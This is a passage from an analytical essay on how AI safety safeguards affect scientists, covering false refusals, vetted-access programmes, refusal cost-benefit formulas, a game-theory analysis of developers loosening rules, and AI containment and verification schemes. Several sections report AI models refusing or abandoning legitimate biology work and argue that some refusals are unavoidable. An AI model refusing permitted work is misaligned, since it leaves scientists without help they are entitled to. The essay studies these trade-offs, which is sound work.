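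A later comparison seems to suggest that the safeguards hinder scientists very little. Claude Fable 5.2, which is public, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which is only for vetted users, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks. But an average over many kinds of science can hide a complete block in one of them. If 1% of the tasks were about virology, a model that refused all of them would lose at most one percentage point but would be useless to a virologist. For protein design, where the safeguards should matter more, Anthropic lists only Mythos's score, 85.1%, so the safeguards' effect on Fable is unclear.

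### Why some false refusals are unavoidable

Anthropic has good reasons to be careful. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a search through 30 days of activity associated with what the company calls adversarial state institutions. The search found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some were dual-use, meaning that the same work could help or harm people.

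The report gives more detail on five biological cases from earlier in the year. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) points out that two of them involved gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the cases, but it did not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

One scientist had used Claude to catalogue molecules from animal venoms and improve on them. The stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the catalogue also covered molecules that paralyse. Many poisons also have medical uses. Several countries tried to turn botulinum toxin into a weapon, and doctors now use tiny amounts of it to treat migraine.

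Asking scientists about their intentions wouldn't be enough to establish whether their work contributes to weapons. The leaders of a weapons programme can describe its work as medicine, and their staff may believe them. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

Suppose that 10,000 people send an AI exactly the same question, and one of them is planning an attack. A safeguard that sees only the question has to treat them all alike. It can refuse everyone, which produces 9,999 false refusals, or it can answer everyone and help the attacker. Refusing some of them at random would only mix the two errors. Let q be the share of askers who intend harm, H the expected harm from answering one of them, and B the benefit of answering an honest asker. Refusing is the better policy if

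$$qH > (1 - q)B$$

With q at one in 10,000, the harm has to be more than 9,999 times the benefit. That could well be true of a question about making bird flu spread between mammals, but it is very hard to believe of one about soap and salt. A better classifier can correct refusals of questions like the one about soap and salt, as Anthropic's August update probably did for many everyday questions. It can't do the same for the bird flu question, because nothing in the text distinguishes honest askers from the attacker. The screening threshold in the earlier example of a million substances had the same problem, except that the missing information was about chemistry rather than people.

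H should include only the harm that the answer makes possible. Refusals therefore prevent the least harm when users can most easily get the answer elsewhere. If an open-weight model would give an attacker an equally good answer, refusing prevents almost nothing, and an honest biologist can use that model too. But Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give an attacker capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". Refusing to provide those capabilities could prevent a great deal of harm, but an honest biologist who is refused has nowhere equally good to go.

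This isn't entirely reassuring, because a weaker substitute may be good enough for an expert. Some substitutes also aren't chatbots. Bettelheim and Owens report a warning from researchers at several universities that developers often release specialised biological models without basic safety assessments.

### Checking the scientist

Anthropic concluded from its cases that the only safe way to offer its strongest biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. Vetting users lowers q, the share who intend harm. If only one vetted user in a million intends harm, refusing is the better policy only when the harm from answering is at least about a million times the benefit, instead of about 10,000 times. Like the tokens that let approved researchers order listed DNA, these programmes save work because the provider vets each customer once instead of every request.

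Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser safeguards for biology. Mythos users must normally let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse, which may worry a drug company with unpublished molecules.

One of OpenAI's several access routes is *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an application form for organisations that want to use its mainline models for work such as developing vaccines, analysing genomes or supporting laboratory research. Applicants must prove their identity and affiliation, and the research must fit their institution's mission. The terms call for controls against misuse by insiders, such as regular reviews of who has access and a named person in charge of monitoring. Organisations must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours of suspecting that someone has misused the access.

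GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable model for life sciences, is harder to get. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported in April that the model would go to selected business customers with strong security. OpenAI's *Request access* calls the release limited and invites eligible institutions to apply, although the company may turn them down for now. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers the model free for defensive work, such as tracking outbreaks and developing treatments.

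Under a separate scheme, OpenAI's models can give select institutions more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but still block anything associated with weapons. OpenAI concedes in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". An institution must request an application through its OpenAI account representative, so it must already be a customer.

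These conditions are reasonable for a large company or university, but they are harder for a two-person start-up to meet, and a student working alone would have little chance. OpenAI's form for biology research gives no decision date, so it is also hard to tell how long applicants wait. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* shows that on 27 August 2026 the company had just enrolled the first participants in an access programme it was setting up with the US government. Everyone else in biology and chemistry was still limited to Opus-class models. By November, life scientists could apply to use Mythos 5.2.

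Even approved users can lose access. OpenAI reserves the right to suspend access without a refund. Anthropic's Mythos 5 became unavailable for a while, and the company restored it to a group of US organisations only after the government approved. Developers can't take back an open-weight model that a laboratory has already downloaded. That may matter more to a scientist planning a three-year project than a slightly higher benchmark score.

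### When refusals are worth leaving over

Scientists can keep using a strict model for most of their work and send only the refused questions to another model. On bede.im, Constantinides and Quick advise finding a backup model for tasks that Claude refuses, but they don't tell people to cancel their subscriptions. The backup could come from the same company, since Opus 5 answered the question that Opus 5.5 refused. Anthropic automated that kind of switch when it had Fable 5 pass questions to Opus 5.

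Suppose the strict model saves a minutes compared with the backup on each task it completes, and each refusal wastes c minutes. If it refuses a share f of tasks, it is still the better first choice when

$$(1 - f)\,a > f\,c$$

If a model saves a biologist five minutes on each task it completes and wastes ten on each one it refuses, it is worth using as long as it refuses less than a third of tasks. But if it tends to stop halfway through a long job and waste an hour, the limit falls to about 8%. The interrupted sessions and erratic refusals are therefore more serious than one would think from how often they happen. A scientist who knows that a model always refuses virology can send that work elsewhere from the start and lose almost no time, but one who can't predict the refusals risks losing an hour each time.

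Anthropic's September report describes a case in which researchers used more permissive models from other developers for requests that Claude would have refused, but kept using Claude for other work, such as editing. They were in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, so they had gone to some trouble to use it. This suggests that a good enough model can keep users despite both refusals and bans, although users this determined are not typical.

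The evidence makes it very plausible that scientists will switch models for a particular task when an unrestricted model can do it for a few cents. The evidence that they leave for good is much weaker. The comparison on bede.im measured answers, and Anthropic's 85% figure measured refusals, but neither tracked what biologists did next. Anthropic could use the August update to find out, by checking whether the biologists who had met the most refusals used Claude less before the update and came back afterwards. That check would still miss people who never tried Fable 5 because they had heard the jokes, and those who gave up on a question instead of asking another model.

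Physical restrictions could make scientists more or less likely to switch to another AI. If an AI runs a sealed laboratory and refuses to make a molecule, the chemist can't get it from another AI for five cents. The chemist has to find another laboratory with the equipment and staff, and perhaps wait weeks. That should keep more users from switching, at least until a competitor offers a similar laboratory with looser rules. But some physical steps are easy to do without any AI. If the laboratory's AI won't post a finished vial to a colleague, and the chemist is allowed to collect it, the chemist can take it to the post office. The AI's developer would then keep its customer, but the new molecule would still leave the site.

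## Would developers or countries that kept the rules be outcompeted?

A developer that kept conservative rules while its rivals dropped them would probably lose business, and a country that was alone in keeping them might lose an industry. But the outcome depends on how much the rules cost, who pays for accidents and whether rivals face the same rules. Drug companies have had to go through a very expensive approval process for more than 60 years, and it hasn't ruined them, because their competitors have to go through it too.

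### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, split a $24 billion-a-year market for AI systems that run laboratories. Following the rules costs a developer $2 billion a year. If only one of them loosens the rules, it takes $6 billion of business a year from the other, because its system accepts requests that the stricter one refuses. Each developer that loosens the rules also causes accidents, which scare customers away from the whole industry and cost each developer an average of $4 billion a year. These invented figures give the following yearly profits in billions of dollars, with A's profit first.

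| | B keeps the rules | B loosens them |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the rules | 10, 10 | 0, 14 |
| A loosens them | 14, 0 | 4, 4 |

If B keeps the rules, A earns 14 by loosening them and 10 by keeping them. If B loosens the rules, A earns 4 by loosening them too and nothing by keeping them. Whatever B does, A earns more by loosening, and the same is true of B. Both therefore loosen the rules and earn 4 each, when they could have earned 10 each by keeping them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the core of the argument that people would abandon conservative rules.

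A developer's gain from loosening is

$$G = c + s - h$$

where c is the cost it saves, s is the business it wins, and h is the share of the accident costs that it bears itself. Here G is 2 + 6 − 4 = 4. The safety tax is c + s, and a developer will keep the rules if the tax is smaller than h. If the rules cost only $1 billion to follow and drove away only $2 billion of business, G would be −1, and both developers would keep them without anyone's help.

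Liability raises h. A developer that loosens causes $8 billion of losses in the industry but bears only half of them, and it bears none of the harm to the public. If courts made it pay for all the industry's losses, G would fall to zero, and any compensation to the public would make loosening a net loss. However, a company can't lose more than it is worth. If loosening creates a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a pandemic that does $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion a year, but a company worth $500 billion faces an expected loss of only $0.5 billion.

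A rule that binds both developers can work without changing the tax. If a regulator catches half of all violations, a fine of more than $8 billion would cancel the $4 billion gain from breaking the rule. Both developers would then earn $10 billion instead of $4 billion, so they might well lobby to make the rule law even though neither would follow it alone. But a third developer in a country without the law could still take their customers.

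The developers might also hold each other to the rules, because they compete year after year. If each threatens to loosen the rules permanently once the other does, a developer that breaks them gains $4 billion in the first year and loses $6 billion in every later year. The threat deters a developer as long as it values next year's profit at least 40% as much as this year's.

Each developer has to be able to tell when the other has loosened its rules. Dalrymple and colleagues think proof certificates would help, because rivals can check them without trusting each other. They point out that several nuclear treaties succeeded partly because each side could verify what the other was doing. Formal verification has this advantage over private testing, but a certificate covers a particular system, so it can't show that the developer isn't running an uncertified AI in another laboratory.

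### How the risk of an accident changes the game

Dalrymple used a similar game in the original 2024 thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. Each of two players chooses between verified AI and unrestricted AI. A score of 1 means winning the race with unrestricted AI and no accident, and 0 means an accident. Dalrymple assumed a 50% chance of an accident with unrestricted AI and a 0.6% chance with verified AI. A player that chooses verified AI when its rival chooses unrestricted AI has a 5% chance of winning. If it loses, it scores only 0.1 even if there is no accident.

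The middle column gives Dalrymple's expected scores. The last column applies the same formulas to a 10% chance of an accident.

| | 50% accident risk | 10% accident risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the rules | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| You loosen alone | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Both loosen | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| You keep them alone | 0.08 | 0.12 |

At a 50% accident risk, neither player gains by loosening the rules if the other keeps them. But being the only one to keep them is the worst outcome, so a player should do so only if it is at least 57% confident that the other will too. Below a risk of about 34%, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. At 10%, for example, the best outcome for a player is to loosen the rules while the other keeps them.

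This seems to me the most useful result in the game.

Nobody knows the real probability of harm, and the developer or country with the lowest estimate has the most reason to loosen its rules. A single one that thinks the risk is low can therefore undo an agreement among others that think it is high.

Dalrymple estimated that players could agree to keep the rules if verified AI delivered more than 5% of unrestricted AI's potential value in the meantime and made the world safe enough for unrestricted AI within 15 years. The threshold is this low because the model gives everyone the full benefits afterwards. If the restrictions were permanent, the same formulas would require verified AI to deliver about half the value of unrestricted AI. The players are companies or governments, which can wait longer for the full benefits than many patients can. A cure for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis that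 arrived in year 11 would be too late for most people who have the disease today.

### Does AI that acts beat AI that advises?

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI that only advises people will lose to AI that acts on its own. By Amdahl's law, a person who must approve each decision limits how fast a trading system can become. People can also make the results worse. Strong chess players used to improve on a computer's moves, but from about 2007 they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes.

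The second reason is that acting helps an AI learn. An AI can learn more from 100 experiments it chooses itself than from 100 that somebody else picked. Gwern adds that an AI that can act can always choose just to give advice, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as one that can only advise.

These arguments are strong for trading and weaker for drugs. One of Gwern's examples of an advisory system is an AI that predicts which molecules will be useful and leaves the trials to doctors. A doctor who spends an hour deciding whether to start a 52-week trial adds about 0.01% to its length. Speed matters more in a laboratory that runs thousands of experiments a day, but conservative physical rules don't require a person to approve each one. An AI in a sealed laboratory could choose and run its own experiments, which would preserve much of the learning advantage, though it would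 still have to wait for people to report what happened to patients.

The point about options is true of raw ability, but customers may prefer a system with fewer options if they trust it more. Gwern concedes that laws and fear of disasters may slow or stop the adoption of AI that acts, "but the pressure will always be there". That seems right, so the rules would need continuing support after they are adopted.

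### How much benefit is enough, and for whom?

Developers could reduce the safety tax by sharing the cost of verification. Dalrymple and colleagues contrast verification with thorough testing, which developers have to repeat for each new system. Suppose a specification and its tools cost $100 million to develop, and each system then costs $1 million to verify or $10 million to test. Verification becomes cheaper overall from the twelfth system onwards. The first developer to pay the $100 million would also help its rivals, so governments have a good reason to fund the tools and give them away.

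In the two-developer game, though, cheaper verification lowers only c, the cost of following the rules. Even if that cost were zero, a developer would still gain $2 billion a year by loosening the rules, because customers would still leave over refused requests.

Dalrymple's earlier plan, a stopgap, required much less of AI. It would have specified avoiding catastrophe and perhaps a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. In the 2022 draft, posted as davidad, Dalrymple also wanted a minimum of good outcomes, such as everyone having the resources to maintain at least their previous standard of living.

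Clean water suits conservative rules well, because engineers can supply it with familiar pipes, filters and chlorine. It would greatly help the roughly two billion people who lack a safe supply at home. But most of them aren't the customers AI developers compete for, and a cancer patient in a rich country would gain very little. A promise to keep everyone at their previous standard of living also offers little to people who expect AI to improve theirs.

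The plan depended on a coalition powerful enough to carry it out, not on developers volunteering. All the coalition's members would be better off by switching, and worldwide limits on computing power would stop anyone else from building something dangerous first. This answers the abandonment argument in theory, but only by assuming the international agreement that is hardest to get. Dalrymple gave the approach only about a 30% chance of working in time.

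Supporters of Bounded AI conjecture that there is a "Goldilocks zone" of systems capable enough to deliver the main benefits of superintelligence but too limited to cause a catastrophe. Their best example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. It has saved biologists a great deal of laboratory work but can't do much else. If such systems were profitable enough, developers might stop racing to build more general ones.

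AlphaFold is good evidence that some systems of this kind exist, but much weaker evidence that they can deliver the main benefits, since predicting a protein's shape is only an early step towards a drug. The supporters also concede that medical research is a high-risk domain, where the abilities that produce large benefits are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage. This is a large concession because critics of conservative rules most want to protect medicine. The idea has also become harder to defend since its supporters set it out in early 2025, when they could point to odd gaps in general models' abilities. Claude, a general model, has since designed proteins that attached to 14 of 15 targets.

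Conservative physical rules don't depend on this conjecture, because they limit an AI's actions rather than its capabilities. A very capable AI could design drugs in a sealed laboratory. Someone outside would still have to test and release them, so the question of who benefits remains.

### What the Safeguarded AI programme has shown

The UK's £59 million programme was supposed to test whether verified AI could compete. Dalrymple wrote in the programme's original thesis that safety would not matter unless a system was "an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives". The goal was to have at least one organisation use a verified system in its everyday operations, in a field where full adoption would be worth billions of pounds. Candidate fields included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and planning clinical trials.

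Dalrymple wanted test problems that scientists already understood in principle and could measure well. That was sensible for a first demonstration, but it ruled out problems like predicting the toxicity of a new drug. Even complete success would therefore have left the hardest cases for conservative rules untested.

The programme changed course before it got that far. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary AI models had improved faster than expected. The programme had been about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for verification, but Dalrymple now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without that work. ARIA later also dropped a planned funding round for physical applications. It had hoped that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, leaving room for a safer way to provide it, but concluded that this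 hope had proved false.

Ammann's programme is now funding eight cybersecurity projects, on problems ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. One of its earlier teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. That team is working with companies on products that could deliver more drugs on time. As of October 2026, the programme had not announced a commercial deployment of a verified AI system. ARIA's *Funded projects* listed cybersecurity funding as still open in September 2026, and the programme runs until the end of 2027, so it may still produce one.

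There is better evidence that verified software without AI can be useful. Ammann cites a US military research programme in which formally verified components, including an operating system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. One of the test systems was a helicopter that could carry people. Proofs for larger systems have taken too much work, but AI may well change that. Selling verified firewalls and control software is therefore a plausible business. But the programme provides very little evidence about whether customers would accept a chemistry laboratory that can't release anything new.

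### Are common rules likely?

Several heads of AI companies have asked for rules that would bind their competitors too, as the two-developer game predicts. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, set out principles for US legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In December 2026, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown.

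*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, Axios, 2026) reports that the plan was received coolly outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", which means that companies shape rules to suit themselves, often by making them too expensive for smaller rivals. The worry is reasonable. A $50 million compliance bill is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but it could bankrupt a start-up, and when the FDA loosened its rules for medical devices, the firms with the least experience of the agency responded most. But a rule can help the company that proposed it and still prevent accidents, so Sacks's charge doesn't settle whether Congress should pass it.

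Amodei's plan is also much less strict than conservative physical rules. It would govern how developers train, test and release their models, but it would not stop an AI from making a new molecule. A 90-day wait would hold developers back much less than a ban on releasing anything new, yet even the wait has met strong opposition.

International rules look less likely still. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Ten days later, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose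 any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...*.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) suggests that the UK use its presidency of the G20 to seek global guardrails, but acknowledges that these would need both the US and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by those two countries. It would restrict dangerous research and the scale of AI training while letting people keep using today's safe applications. Much of the harm from these limits would fall on patients waiting for better AI to find a cure. The US could change its position quickly after a serious accident or an election, but for now it would be unwise to design a safety rule that works only if both countries adopt it.

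Open-weight models make the problem harder. The best ones are Chinese and only some months behind the strongest public models. People who download one can retrain it to refuse less, and no later law can recall every copy. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in UK regulation that include safeguards for such irreversible releases, liability, and a power to stop dangerous systems. If a government made its own developers' models follow conservative rules, a determined chemist might need to wait only a few months for an unrestricted model of similar ability.

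### Putting the rules on laboratories

Governments could put the rules on synthesis machines and laboratories instead. A DNA synthesiser that requires a signed approval for each sequence won't make an unapproved one, whether Claude, a downloaded model or a graduate student designed it. Scientists who switched to a more permissive model would get a different answer, but they still couldn't get the DNA without approval. In the two-developer game, s would fall towards zero, because a developer couldn't win customers by accepting requests for sequences that the machine wouldn't make.

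This approach needs agreement from fewer people in AI, but it also has gaps. Laboratories already own synthesisers without such controls, and much of chemistry uses ordinary glassware, which nobody could realistically lock. The competition could also move from AI developers to countries, since a government might attract drug companies by letting its laboratories do what others forbid. That would be tolerable if it endangered only the volunteers and customers of the companies that moved, but a virus that escaped from a laboratory there could spread to other countries.

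Countries with large markets have some power over laboratories elsewhere because they control what can be sold within their borders. For example, a company that discovers a drug in China still needs the FDA's approval to market it in the United States. If a country with a large market refused to buy drugs from laboratories without proper containment, many foreign companies would have a strong reason to adopt it. Such a restriction wouldn't deter terrorists, because they aren't trying to sell anything.

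### Why drug approval survived

Drug approval shows that an industry can survive under very expensive safety rules. In 1962, US law began requiring companies to show that a new drug works, in addition to showing that it is safe. The number of new drugs fell sharply afterwards, and economists still argue about how much of the fall the law caused. Developing a drug now costs billions of dollars, yet large drug companies usually lobby for faster reviews rather than an end to them.

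One reason is that approval makes a drug more valuable. Patients can't tell by taking a pill whether it works, and most doctors can't test it themselves, so they and the insurers who pay for it rely on the FDA's judgement. US companies can sell dietary supplements without proving that they work, but insurers rarely pay for them, and companies can't charge as much for a vitamin as for a cancer drug. A similar effect in the two-developer game would make s negative. If a developer that loosened the rules lost $3 billion of business instead of winning $6 billion, G would be −5, and it would keep the rules even if its rival didn't.

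The comparison is limited because the law also gives buyers little choice. A partial test came in 2018, when Congress let patients with life-threatening illnesses take some experimental drugs without the FDA's permission. Few have done so. That may show that people value approval, but companies have also been reluctant to supply the drugs.

A more important difference is that the FDA lets companies sell drugs that succeed in trials. Companies spend billions on those trials because they can earn the money back, while a strict no-novel-release rule would give them nothing to earn. Even the FDA had to loosen its rules when people were dying while they waited for drugs. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded its headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and by 1992 it had created a route that let companies sell some drugs on early evidence of benefit while they finished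 the trials.
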